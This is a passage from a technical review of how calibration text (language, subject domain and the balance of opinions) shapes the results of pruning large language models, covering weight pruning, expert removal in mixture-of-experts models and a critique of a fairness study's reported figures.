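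| SparseGPT, English | 31.0% | 39.5% | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| SparseGPT, language of the test | 32.8% | 40.7% | 47.9% | 32.7% |
| Wanda, English | 30.5% | 38.3% | 49.9% | 30.1% |
| Wanda, language of the test | 30.6% | 38.8% | 50.8% | 30.3% |

The scores in the Belebele and MMLU columns may be unreliable. On the English version of Belebele, the dense model scored 42.1%, while every model pruned with Wanda scored above 66%. Removing half the weights cannot plausibly have improved the model's reading that much. The same dense model scored 58.2% on this test in the paper's quantization experiment. The scores probably depend partly on whether the model answers in the format the testing software accepts, so the nine-point gain on Belebele under SparseGPT may not reflect better comprehension.

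The results on ARC and HellaSwag look more normal. Matching the calibration text's language to the test's improved scores by one to two points under SparseGPT and by half a point or less under Wanda. With the English tests excluded, the gain was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, falling from 2.1 to 0.2 points on ARC and from about 1.5 to 0.6 on HellaSwag, although Kurz and colleagues pruned the larger model only once per language.

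They conclude that calibrating on the target language does not guarantee the best task performance. For example, under Wanda, Llama 3 8B scored 57.3% on Spanish Belebele with German calibration text and 55.1% with Spanish text. The target language was still the best single choice. It gave the highest score in 58% of the comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% for Aya 23, while a random choice among seven languages would do so in about 14%. If French behaves like Spanish and German, French text is worth using with SparseGPT and will make little difference to task scores with Wanda.

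### Why low perplexity can hide lost knowledge

Perplexity is an average over tokens, and grammar, spelling and common phrases largely determine most of them. Suppose that one token in 50 depends on recalling a fact, and that pruning cuts the probability of the right token in those cases from 50% to 5% while leaving the others unchanged. The average log-probability falls by ln(10)/50, or 0.046, so a model could lose most of its factual recall while its perplexity rose by less than 5%, for example from 10 to 10.47. The statistics that guide pruning have the same bias, so calibrating on French mostly protects what is common in French text.

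Kurz and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B lost most of its ability to answer factual questions in German after pruning with SparseGPT, whichever language they calibrated on. They tested this with MKQA, where the model has to answer in its own words without a passage to read. With German calibration text, its German MKQA score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 27.0 to 10.3, although its German perplexity was only 27% above the dense model's. The score fell to 8.6 with English text and 10.4 with Chinese text.

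### What changes inside the model

Their explanation is that calibrating on a language protects the features specific to it but does little to protect the knowledge and reasoning that all languages share. To test this, they ran the Belebele questions through Llama 3 8B in six languages, before and after pruning with SparseGPT, and averaged each layer's output over each question. They then looked for the few directions in which the averages for different languages differ. They counted the part of an output along those directions as language-specific and the rest as language-agnostic.

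Matching the calibration language reduced the change in the language-specific part, mainly in the early and final layers. The language-agnostic part changed by a similar amount for every calibration language, and changed most in the middle layers. This fits the good perplexity and weak factual recall. However, the language-agnostic part is what remains after subtraction, and it may contain much besides knowledge and reasoning. Kurz and colleagues did not restore it to test whether that recovered the lost answers.

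Calibrating on German, English or Chinese produced nearly the same pruning masks for the first layer's attention inputs, with an overlap above 0.95. For the attention output and the last step of the feed-forward network, the masks agreed most between about the third and fifteenth layers. Kurz and colleagues take this as a sign that the early and late layers handle the particular language, while the middle layers process content common to all three. The masks for the attention output also varied between samples of the same language, especially after the twentieth layer, so some of the disagreement between languages is sampling noise.

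They also looked at individual feed-forward neurons that respond mainly to one language. These neurons activate rarely but produce large outputs when they do. Pruning preserved the average size of those outputs but changed how often the neurons activated, even when the calibration text was in that language.

### Mixtures of languages

A mixture is an obvious choice for a model that serves several languages. Kurz and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on ten pairs of languages, on five languages and on all seven, always with 512 sequences in total. These are averages for Llama 3 8B over the tested languages:

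| Calibration text | ARC | HellaSwag | Belebele | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.0% | 39.5% | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Russian | 32.0% | 39.8% | 50.6% | 37.5% |
| English and Russian | 31.6% | 39.8% | 43.6% | 32.5% |
| Arabic and Russian | 31.6% | 40.0% | 52.7% | 35.9% |
| All seven languages | 32.2% | 40.2% | 53.3% | 34.9% |

On ARC and HellaSwag, calibrating on the seven-language mixture gave scores within about half a point of calibrating only on the test language, which made up just a seventh of the mixture. One pruned model can therefore serve all of these languages about as well as a separate model for each. Kurz and colleagues found no rule for predicting which pairs of calibration and test languages work well. Russian text gave the best MMLU score of any single language in all six tested languages, including English, so its advantage did not come from matching the test language.

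*Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (2024) had earlier proposed mixing languages in proportion to their share of the model's training data. In its experiments on BLOOM, a large multilingual model, languages more similar to the calibration language lost less performance. Kurz and colleagues saw no such pattern in their task scores.

A mixture can also fail badly for a language outside it. In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, Pandhare and Dhoka (2026) removed whole blocks from three small models, choosing those that changed the direction of the activations least. They compared English calibration text with an equal mixture of English, Hindi and Marathi, leaving out Tamil as a test. With six blocks removed from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the mixture cut the average rise in perplexity over Hindi, Marathi and Tamil from 89% to 31%. The mixture also improved Gemma-2-2B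 in all three languages at every depth they tried.

In Llama-3.2-1B with two blocks removed, calibrating on the mixture instead of English improved Hindi and Marathi perplexity but made Tamil perplexity about 17 times as high. The model was badly damaged even with English calibration, as its average perplexity across the three languages had risen about fifteenfold. This result is better evidence for testing each language separately than for calibrating on English.

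### Recognising an answer and producing it

Most of the tests above are multiple-choice, and their scores can hide damage that users would notice. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same questions in two formats, one with four possible answers and one where the model had to write its own. They used TyDiQA, a multilingual set of questions with accompanying passages, and pruned Qwen3-8B with Wanda to 50% sparsity. When the model had to write its own answers, pruning reduced accuracy by only 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili.

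They then tracked the questions that the dense model had answered correctly in both formats. After pruning, the model still chose the right answer from the list but failed to write it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions, so a model that always writes its most probable token would not produce it.

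Much of the lost accuracy was recoverable. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was right for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% afterwards. Showing the model one worked example cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. But in Bengali and Telugu, ten attempts produced a right answer to only 12% of the questions the pruned model had got wrong, so pruning may have removed more of the knowledge in those languages. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion weights, accuracy fell at least as much on multiple-choice questions as on open-ended ones.

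Wen and colleagues tested whether English calibration text caused the gap between multiple choice and open answering, using a balanced calibration set covering nine languages. The balanced set raised accuracy in both formats but left the average gap almost unchanged. They report gaps of 43.8 and 43.6 points without labelling them, but the order in which they name the conditions implies that the first is for English-only calibration and the second for the balanced set. If English text caused the gap by removing weights that other languages need to produce answers, the balanced set should have helped open answering more than multiple choice.

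This makes it unlikely that the lack of other languages in the calibration text is the main cause of the gap. It is weaker evidence about how much of the gap comes from pruning. The dense model already scored 90.0% with choices and 46.9% without, a difference of 43 points, so most of the remaining gap exists because multiple choice is easier. The test covers only Wanda. SparseGPT depends more on its calibration text, so balanced data might affect the two formats differently there.

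### Building language differences into the score

Wanda's norms pool all the calibration texts, so an input that matters a great deal in one language and little in the others can end up with a low score even when the set covers many languages. Choenni and Titov (2025), in *M-Wanda*, changed the score to protect such inputs:

S_ij = |W_ij| × (‖X_j‖₂ + λ × V_j) × P_j

V_j is the variation in input j's mean activation between languages, divided by the variation in its activation within each language. P_j is the share of tokens for which the input's absolute value exceeds a small threshold, so inputs that rarely activate get a lower score. Choenni and Titov chose the constant λ, which sets the weight of the language term, by a small search for each model.

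M-Wanda also gives each layer its own sparsity. It removes fewer weights from layers whose activations are similar across languages, on the assumption that those layers carry what the languages share.

Choenni and Titov calibrated on 15 languages within the usual 128 sequences, using 16 in English and eight in each other language. At 50% sparsity, M-Wanda gave lower average perplexity than Wanda for all six models tested, by 2% to 7%. For Llama 3 8B, average perplexity was 11.38 before pruning, 19.59 with Wanda and 18.57 with M-Wanda, so M-Wanda avoided about an eighth of the increase. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 56.60% with Wanda to 57.77% with M-Wanda. M-Wanda was better than Wanda with each of three random samples.

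Almost all of this gain comes from the layer sparsities. On the 8B model, Wanda with its original score and M-Wanda's layer sparsities reached a perplexity of 18.61, and switching to the new score lowered it by only another 0.04. The 3B model showed the same pattern, but on the 1B model the score accounted for about a quarter of the gain. At 70% sparsity, M-Wanda halved the average perplexity, but it stayed above 800, which is too high for the model to be useful.

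When Choenni and Titov calibrated M-Wanda on random subsets of the 15 languages, subsets with more varied grammar tended to give lower perplexity. A few subsets beat the full set.

### Languages with little training data

Languages that are rare in a model's training data lose the most from pruning, and multilingual calibration does not fully prevent this. Choenni and Titov found that going from 45% to 50% sparsity under Wanda raised perplexity most in underrepresented languages, even though all of them were in the calibration set. Their method, M-Wanda, also helped with languages outside the calibration set, lowering average perplexity from 20.09 to 18.98 across 15 of them, including Swahili, Tamil and Zulu.

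The largest measured benefit of matching the language is for Lithuanian, which makes up 0.17% of a recent web crawl. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) removed a quarter or half of the experts from four models. When they removed a quarter using English calibration text, the median loss on Belebele was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One version of Qwen3-30B scored 93.3% in English, but its Lithuanian score fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, which is below chance.

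Calibrating on Lithuanian raised Lithuanian accuracy by an average of 25.5 points across both pruning levels and never significantly lowered English accuracy. With an equal mixture of the two languages, the gain was only 3.0 points smaller. The gain from calibrating on Lithuanian was larger when Rasymas and Kvedaras used European Parliament proceedings, which have the same content in both languages, so differences in subject matter do not explain the gain.

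The models calibrated on English also often failed to stop generating text when translating into Lithuanian. With a quarter of the experts removed, about a third of the words in the translations they did finish looked Lithuanian but appeared in neither the reference translations nor the dense models' output. Some of these words may be rare but correct forms.

English calibration text transfers better to languages that models know well. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that English calibration stayed competitive across seven languages at moderate expert pruning but fell behind when few experts remained. Rasymas and Kvedaras say that all seven languages have plenty of training data, and they cite He and colleagues as finding that calibration language has large effects that differ between models.

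Results for Swahili are less consistent. In the 70-billion-weight Llama pruned with SparseGPT, Swahili text raised the Swahili Belebele score from 61.1% to 67.3% compared with English text. In Aya 23 35B, it lowered the score from 40.2% to 38.8%. Both results come from single pruning runs. Swahili text was also among the worst calibration data for tasks in other languages, so calibrating only on a language the model barely knows seems to be a poor choice if the model must also work in other languages.

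## Removing whole experts from mixture-of-experts models

Removing whole experts can make a model sensitive to the choice of calibration text at a much lower level of pruning than removing individual weights does. LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 93% of its coding ability after Xu and colleagues removed 30% of its weights using Wanda calibrated on C4. But one mixture-of-experts model lost more than three quarters of its coding score after a quarter of its experts were removed using C4 as the calibration text.

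### How routing works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. If h is the list of activations for a token, the router multiplies it by a small weight matrix to get one number per expert, z = W_r h. It selects the k experts with the highest numbers and usually turns those numbers into weights, called gates, that add up to 1:

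g_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum covers only the selected experts.

All other experts have a gate of zero and do no work on that token. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

y = Σ g_i × E_i(h).

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B has 64 and uses six, plus two shared experts that process every token. Each model uses only about 3 billion weights per token, but the computer has to hold all of its weights in memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMER* that removing half of Qwen3's experts reduces the memory needed to load it from 56.9 to 29.9 gigabytes.

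After an expert is removed, the router sends its tokens to the next-best remaining expert. Other tokens are unaffected in that layer. If the router sends few calibration tokens to an expert, removing that expert therefore appears to do almost no harm.

### Scoring an expert

Most methods run the calibration text through the model, record which tokens the router sends to each expert, and remove the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. These are three common scores, where n_i is the number of tokens sent to expert i and the sums cover only those tokens:

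Frequency = n_i

Expert activation norm (EAN) = Σ ‖E_i(h)‖

REAP = (1/n_i) × Σ g_i(h) × ‖E_i(h)‖

Frequency counts how often the router uses an expert, and EAN adds up the size of its outputs. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) introduce REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) in *REAP the Experts*. They show that when expert i replaces a removed expert j, the main part of the resulting error is at most g_j × (‖E_j(h)‖ + ‖E_i(h)‖). The replacement differs from token to token, so REAP uses only the removed expert's part, g_j × ‖E_j(h)‖. It averages this value instead of summing it so that an important expert doesn't score low merely because it is rarely used.

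The following numbers, invented for illustration, show where this helps and where it doesn't. Each row describes an expert's activity on 1,000 tokens.

| Expert and text | Tokens sent | Gate | Output size | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General expert, web text | 400 | 0.20 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Rare specialist, web text | 10 | 0.30 | 10 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Coding expert, web text | 5 | 0.08 | 5 | 25 | 0.4 |
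| Coding expert, code | 300 | 0.30 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.0 |

On web text, frequency and EAN would remove both specialists before the general expert. REAP keeps the first specialist because the router gives it a large weight on the few tokens it receives. It still removes the coding expert, which receives few web tokens and has a small router weight on those. If no tokens in the text are routed to an expert, frequency and EAN are zero and REAP has nothing to average, however important that expert is for another task. Wanda is less exposed to this problem because every token passes through every weight matrix and Wanda's score also includes the size of the weight.

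### Web text against code

Liu and colleagues used REAP to remove a quarter of ERNIE's experts. The pruned model averaged 12.6% on code when they calibrated on C4 and 53.4% when they calibrated on programming exercises, compared with 55.7% for the dense model. Its multiple-choice average differed by only two points, at 68.5% with C4 and 66.5% with code. Lasby and colleagues had found almost the same gap on code when they tested this model, with scores of 13.3% after calibrating on C4 and 51.2% after calibrating on code.

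Removing experts at random did much less damage to coding than choosing them by scores calibrated on C4. In Liu and colleagues' test, ERNIE scored 41.6% on code after losing a random quarter of its experts. Random removal takes coding experts only in proportion to their number, whereas scoring experts on web text removes a disproportionate share of them.

REAP is also the least sensitive of the three scores to this problem. Lasby and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts with each of them:

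| Score | Code, calibrated on C4 | Code, calibrated on code | Multiple choice, calibrated on C4 | Multiple choice, calibrated on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Frequency | 0.0% | 55.3% | 70.9% | 60.0% |
| EAN | 0.0% | 55.4% | 71.3% | 60.3% |
| REAP | 50.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% | 66.5% |

When pruned using EAN with C4 as calibration data, the model kept 99% of its multiple-choice average but solved no programming problems. Calibrating on code instead preserved 99% of the coding score and lowered the multiple-choice average by 12 points.

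The contrast is weaker in Mixtral-8x7B, which has only eight large experts per layer. After REAP removed a quarter of them, the model scored 23.0% on code with C4 calibration and 26.3% with code calibration, compared with 29.6% before pruning. Each expert probably handles a wider range of text, so few appear unneeded when the calibration data is web pages.

Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from two much larger models, using calibration data that included programming, tool calls and records of software agents at work. They describe the pruning as nearly lossless on code, but the models did worse on other tasks. The code score of Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion weights, fell only from 63.1% to 62.4%. Its multiple-choice average fell from 78.0% to 64.3%, and its score on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the calibration data contained tool calls.

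### Mixing web text and code

A mixture recovers most of the lost coding ability without giving up multiple-choice accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested two mixtures under REAP, always with about 4.2 million tokens in total:

| Calibration text | ERNIE, 25% removed: code | Multiple choice | ERNIE, 50% removed: code | Multiple choice | Qwen3, 50% removed: code | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
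| None (dense model) | 55.7% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 72.1% | 61.9% | 73.7% |
| C4 | 12.6% | 68.5% | 1.2% | 59.2% | 4.6% | 62.8% |
| Code | 53.4% | 66.5% | 45.7% | 57.7% | 59.0% | 59.6% |
| Half code, half C4 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 58.6% | 54.5% | 66.6% |
| One quarter code | 50.1% | 69.2% | 30.1% | 59.8% | 54.7% | 67.0% |

With a quarter of ERNIE's experts removed, calibration text that was one-quarter code produced 92% of the coding gain from calibrating on code alone. The share was also 92% for Qwen3 with half its experts removed, but only 65% for ERNIE with half removed. Xu and colleagues found similar diminishing returns when pruning individual weights.

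The mixture with one quarter code also beat pure C4 on multiple choice in every case, by 4.2 points for Qwen3 with half its experts removed. Liu and colleagues do not explain this gain. The programming set consists of instructions and answers, so it may activate question-handling experts more than ordinary web pages do.

### Mathematics, and what replaces a removed expert

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between multiple choice and mathematics. It studied MoNE, which scores each expert by multiplying how often the router uses it by how much its output varies. MoNE removes the lowest-scoring experts and replaces each with a constant, its average output on the calibration text. With general text as calibration data and a quarter of the experts removed, three models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of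 their GSM8K scores and at most 17% of their coding scores.

Calibrating on mathematics problems prevented nearly all of the loss on GSM8K. OLMoE, a small open model, scored 44.28% with half of its experts removed, compared with 45.49% before pruning. For this test, Ali and colleagues let the router choose another expert instead of using MoNE's constant, so some of the improvement over their general-text results may come from that change rather than the calibration data.

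Calibrating on mathematics text can lower accuracy on other tasks, although the drop was small in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* reports that calibrating on competition problems instead of C4 raised accuracy on MathQA from 38.9% to 40.8% and lowered it on MMLU from 61.7% to 58.5%.

The choice of replacement for removed experts complicates comparisons between methods. Some models, including OLMoE, were trained without scaling the router's gates to add up to 1. Rescaling the gates of the remaining experts as though the removed ones had never existed lowered the nine-task averages of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by between 0.8 and 8.5 points. Many implementations do this by default, so a method's score can understate how well it chose which experts to remove. When a method replaces experts with constants or small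 fitted functions, it computes them from the calibration text, so that text affects the replacements as well as the choice of experts to remove.

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, changing the kind of calibration text altered the set of removed experts four to nine times as much as drawing a new sample of general text. For models that read both text and images, the calibration text seems to matter more than the images. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test that removed half the experts from Qwen3-VL and switched the calibration data from general image descriptions to material about charts. Switching only the text reversed 776 of 6,144 decisions to keep or remove an expert, and switching only the images reversed 248.

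### Choosing experts as a group

Scoring experts one at a time ignores overlap between them. Two experts may each look important although either could do most of the other's work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, choose experts one after another, so that each choice takes the earlier ones into account. Let V_e be expert e's gated output over the calibration tokens, and let R be the part of the layer's output that the experts chosen so far do not reproduce. Adding expert e reduces the squared error by

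Δ_e = 2⟨R, V_e⟩ − ‖V_e‖²,

where ⟨R, V_e⟩ multiplies the two sets of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. OMP-MoE keeps the expert with the largest Δ_e, updates R and repeats. It also lets some layers keep more experts than others, depending on how quickly the error falls and how much of the router's total weight the kept experts cover.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, OMP-MoE averaged higher than MoNE on six multiple-choice tests. With a quarter of the experts removed, OMP-MoE scored 63.3% and MoNE 61.6%, compared with 64.0% for the unpruned model. With half removed, they scored 59.7% and 54.7%, so OMP-MoE kept 93.3% of the original average. OMP-MoE took 641 seconds on eight GPUs to select experts. An older method that searches for the best subset of experts took almost six hours and scored 51.5%.

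These six tests cannot show whether OMP-MoE protects coding, since EAN kept a larger share of its multiple-choice average on the same model while losing all of its coding ability. Like the simpler scores, the formula cannot detect the value of an expert that the calibration text never uses. For such an expert, V_e is zero and so is Δ_e, so OMP-MoE will first choose any expert that reduces the error.

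### How much calibration text is enough

Researchers disagree about whether the amount of text matters. Liu and colleagues increased the C4 sample for REAP from 0.5 to 2.1 million tokens and saw significant changes on half of their benchmarks. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* concludes that more text brings little consistent benefit beyond a small sample. The two tests differed in almost every respect:

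| | Test with large changes | Test with little change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-30B, 128 experts per layer | gpt-oss-20b, 32 experts per layer |
| Experts removed | Half | A quarter |
| Method | REAP | Search for the subset that best reproduces each layer's output |
| Tasks | Code, writing, mathematics, multiple choice | Mathematics and exam questions |

They agree that more text does not steadily improve the result. In Liu and colleagues' test, some scores rose with more tokens and others fell. They disagree about stability, which should be lower in a heavily pruned model with many small experts. Many of its experts lie near the cutoff, and REAP's average for a rarely used expert uses few tokens, so more text can change that expert's rank. A new sample of the same size might change the ranks similarly, in which case the changes would be due more to sampling noise than to the amount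 of text.

The test on gpt-oss-20b may also have been too easy to reveal differences between calibration sources. All the pruned models in the comparison scored higher than the dense model on both MathQA and MMLU. Pruning is unlikely to have improved the model, so these benchmarks may not detect moderate damage to it. The test also included no programming tasks, where the choice of experts has had the largest effects.

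The choice of experts seems to depend much more on the kind of calibration text than on the amount. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) selects eight experts per layer to build a smaller ordinary model. Using between a quarter and twice the reference amount of text left at least 91.7% of the selection unchanged, while switching from Wikipedia text to code, mathematics, instructions or benchmark questions changed 22% to 30% of it. The final models differed by 1.0 to 1.6 points on average, but the tests were again multiple choice.

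### Ranking experts without calibration text

Liu and colleagues avoid the choice of text altogether. Their method, AIMER, scores an expert from its weights alone:

AIMER = ‖w‖₁ / (√N × ‖w‖₂)

Here w is the list of all N weights in the expert, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if all weights have the same size and falls towards 1/√N as a few weights become much larger than the rest. AIMER removes the experts with the highest scores.

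For example, an expert with weights 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, and one with weights 2, 0, 0 and 0 scores 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. AIMER would remove the first. A score based on overall size, like magnitude pruning of single weights, could not separate them, since ‖w‖₂ is 2 for both. On the five models Liu and colleagues tested, AIMER scored every expert in 0.22 to 2.06 seconds, compared with 0.75 to 2.96 hours for REAP.

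It is less obvious why concentrated weights indicate that an expert is worth keeping. Liu and colleagues found that the experts AIMER keeps produce less similar outputs than the original set did, and argue that a varied set preserves more abilities. Variety cannot be the full explanation, because EAN kept the second most varied set when half of ERNIE's experts were removed, yet the pruned model scored 0.4% on code.

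These are results with half the experts removed, where REAP and EAN used C4:

| Method | ERNIE: code | Mathematics | Multiple choice | Qwen3: code | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 55.7% | 80.4% | 72.1% | 61.9% | 86.2% | 73.7% |
| REAP | 1.2% | 37.3% | 59.2% | 4.6% | 84.9% | 62.8% |
| EAN | 0.4% | 4.6% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 34.1% | 69.7% |
| Random | 11.6% | 30.9% | 58.4% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 40.9% |
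| AIMER | 16.3% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 36.1% | 57.9% | 63.8% |

AIMER had the best average rank on four of the five models and tied for best on the fifth. On Qwen3, it avoids the worst failures but scores 27 points below REAP on mathematics. A good average rank can also include a poor result on one task. OLMoE scored 1.3% on code after AIMER removed a quarter of its experts, compared with 5.6% after random removal and 18.7% for the dense model.

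AIMER is much less accurate than task-specific calibration when the user knows what the model will be used for. On coding tasks, REAP calibrated on code beat AIMER by 7.9 points on ERNIE and 2.2 on Qwen3 with a quarter of the experts removed, and by 29.4 and 22.9 points with half removed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that pruning for a specific task may still need calibration data.

Even a calibration mixture with one quarter code did better than AIMER in most comparisons. Under REAP, it gave higher coding scores for both models at both pruning levels, and its multiple-choice averages were equal or higher. It also did better on creative writing in three of the four cases. The exception was Qwen3 with half its experts removed, where AIMER scored 41.3 out of 100 and the mixture 30.1. Neither code nor C4 targets creative writing, and a method that uses no text is most useful for abilities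 that the calibration set leaves out.

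## Balance of political and product opinions in summaries

Calibration texts can also differ in the opinions they express. Huang and colleagues tested whether this matters by calibrating pruning on left-leaning tweets, right-leaning tweets and several mixtures, then using the pruned models to summarise political tweets. They ran the same experiment with positive and negative product reviews. Their study appears to be the only published one that varies the opinions in a calibration set.

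### The experiment

In each test, a model wrote a short summary of either 30 political tweets or eight reviews of one product. Half the texts came from each side (left and right, or positive and negative), so a fair summary would give the two sides equal space. Each task used 100 sets of texts.

Huang and colleagues pruned TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and the base version of Llama 3 8B, removing between 10% and 40% of the weights without a required pattern. They used SparseGPT, Wanda, GBLM-Pruner, a gradient-only version of GBLM-Pruner, and their own new method, HGLA. They left magnitude pruning and 50% sparsity out of the fairness tests because both damaged the summaries too much.

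They built seven calibration sets for each task, each with 128 collections of tweets or reviews:

| Calibration set | Contents |
|---|---|
| One-sided input (two sets) | Only left-leaning or only right-leaning tweets; only positive or only negative reviews |
| Balanced input | Equal numbers from both sides in every collection |
| Mixed input | Half the collections one-sided, half balanced |
| Biased output | Collections for which the unpruned model wrote a completely one-sided summary |
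| Fair output | Collections for which it wrote an evenly balanced summary |
| Mixed output | Half from each of the two kinds above |

To build the last three sets, the researchers had the unpruned model summarise 50,000 random collections and selected from the results. The sequences were 512 tokens long, a quarter of the usual length, because most collections were about that size. Three models, five methods, seven sets and four sparsities give 420 pruned models for each task.

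### Measuring the balance of a summary

The main measure is the second-order statistical parity difference, or SPD. It comes from an earlier paper by the same team, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*. A classifier labels each sentence of the summary as left-leaning or right-leaning. When there are only two sides, the published formula simplifies to

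SPD = (left-leaning share of the source) − (left-leaning share of the summary).

If half the tweets lean left, and the summary has four left-leaning sentences and one right-leaning one, SPD is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Zero means the summary has the same balance as its source, and a negative value means it leans further left. For reviews, SPD uses the positive share instead of the left-leaning share.

The classifier correctly labelled 92% of the tweets in its own test, but it has no neutral category, so it labels every neutral sentence as left or right. If it tends to label these sentences as left, every model will appear to lean left.

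The other three measures come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. They estimate each side's share of a summary by comparing its words and meaning with that side's texts. In the example above, suppose that this method also gives the left 80% and the right 20%:

| Measure | What it calculates | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary unfair rate (BUR) | Share of summaries in which any side gets less than 80% of its share of the source | Unfair, because 20% is less than 80% of 50% |
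| Unfair error rate (UER) | Average shortfall across the sides | (0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.15 |
| Second-order fairness (SOF) | Average distance of the shortfalls from their mean | 0.15 |

Lower values are better for all three. With two sides, SOF equals UER under the published formulas, because only one side can fall short. Huang and colleagues report different values for SOF and UER, so their code must calculate at least one of them differently from the published formulas.

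None of these measures reflects how good the text is as a summary. Huang and colleagues show a biased summary with one positive and four negative sentences, and a fairer one with three positive and four negative. The fairer one reads like sentences copied from the reviews, and it includes the marks that separated the reviews in the prompt.

### Does the pruning method matter more than the calibration set?

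Huang and colleagues conclude that the pruning method affects fairness more than the calibration set does. They support this with two sets of standard deviations. One shows how much the results of a single pruning method vary across calibration sets, and the other shows how much the results from a single calibration set vary across methods. These are the averages:

| Measure | Tweets, across sets | Tweets, across methods | Reviews, across sets | Reviews, across methods |
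|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 0.1298 | 0.1484 | 0.0806 | 0.1125 |
| BUR | 0.0475 | 0.0524 | 0.0341 | 0.0419 |
| UER | 0.0057 | 0.0064 | 0.0031 | 0.0038 |
| SOF | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

They describe the variation across methods as substantially larger, but for tweets it is only 9% to 14% larger. For reviews, it is 40% larger on SPD, about 23% larger on BUR and UER, and the same on SOF.

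Much of the difference on SPD comes from inconsistent scoring of HGLA. The SPD results show how much pruning reduced a model's lean, so a positive number means the summaries became more balanced. The unpruned model's lean is the gap between the two sides' shares of the summary, which is twice SPD. But for HGLA with the five sets that are not one-sided, the calculation subtracts SPD itself from that gap. This halves the pruned model's lean and makes HGLA look much better than it was.

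For example, Gemma 2B had an SPD of about −0.393 on reviews before pruning and −0.406 after HGLA removed 10% of its weights using the balanced set. The summaries had become slightly less balanced, but the reported result is an improvement of 0.378. In the reported results for tweets, HGLA improves Llama 3 8B in 16 of the 20 settings that use these five sets. On a consistent scale, it improves the model in eight of them.

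The SPD standard deviations can be reproduced from the reported results for Llama 3 8B alone, with all four sparsities pooled, so they can also be recalculated without HGLA. For tweets, the average standard deviation is then 0.139 across calibration sets and 0.141 across methods, which are nearly identical. For reviews, the averages are 0.072 and 0.084. Because the sparsities are pooled, the averages across calibration sets and across methods both include the effect of removing more weights.

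For the four existing methods, most of the reported changes on tweets at 20% sparsity and above don't match the raw SPD values in the same paper. For Llama 3 8B pruned to 40% sparsity using Wanda and the fair-output set, the reported change implies that 91% of the summary's sentences leaned left, but the raw value implies 63%. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, we can't tell from this experiment whether the method or the calibration set matters more.

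The conclusion would also be narrow, even if it were right. All seven calibration sets for political summaries came from one collection of tweets, which also supplied the test material, and the sets differed mainly in their balance of opinions. None contained web pages, news, code or another language, so the experiment gives no evidence that the source of calibration text is unimportant for fairness. Someone who prunes a model on C4 cannot tell from this experiment whether political tweets would have been a better choice.

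### How HGLA works

HGLA stands for "high gradient, low activation". It removes weights that do little while the model reads the calibration text but have a strong influence on what it writes. The score divides Wanda's score by the size of the weight's gradient:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂ / ‖G_ij‖

HGLA divides each weight's Wanda score by its gradient norm and removes the weights with the lowest results. If one weight has a Wanda score of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, and another has a Wanda score of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, their HGLA scores are 0.5 and 1. HGLA would remove the first weight, while Wanda would remove the second. GBLM-Pruner adds the gradient term, so like Wanda, it would keep the first.

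Huang and colleagues use one-sided text to find weights that are inactive for a particular point of view. For a left-leaning model, they calibrate on right-leaning tweets. HGLA then tends to keep the weights that respond to right-leaning opinions and remove others that strongly affect the output. The researchers suggest that the removed weights may hold patterns that bias the summary, but they did not examine what those weights do.

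Removing weights with large gradients is risky, because small changes to them affect the model's predictions the most. Huang and colleagues report that very large gradients dominated their original score and that some models collapsed. They then rescaled the gradients so that the average gradient matches the average Wanda score. As published, this multiplies every gradient in a weight matrix by the same number, which cannot change the ranking of the weights within that matrix. The fix can only work if the method compares weights from different matrices or the code differs from the formula.

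### Left-only and right-only calibration

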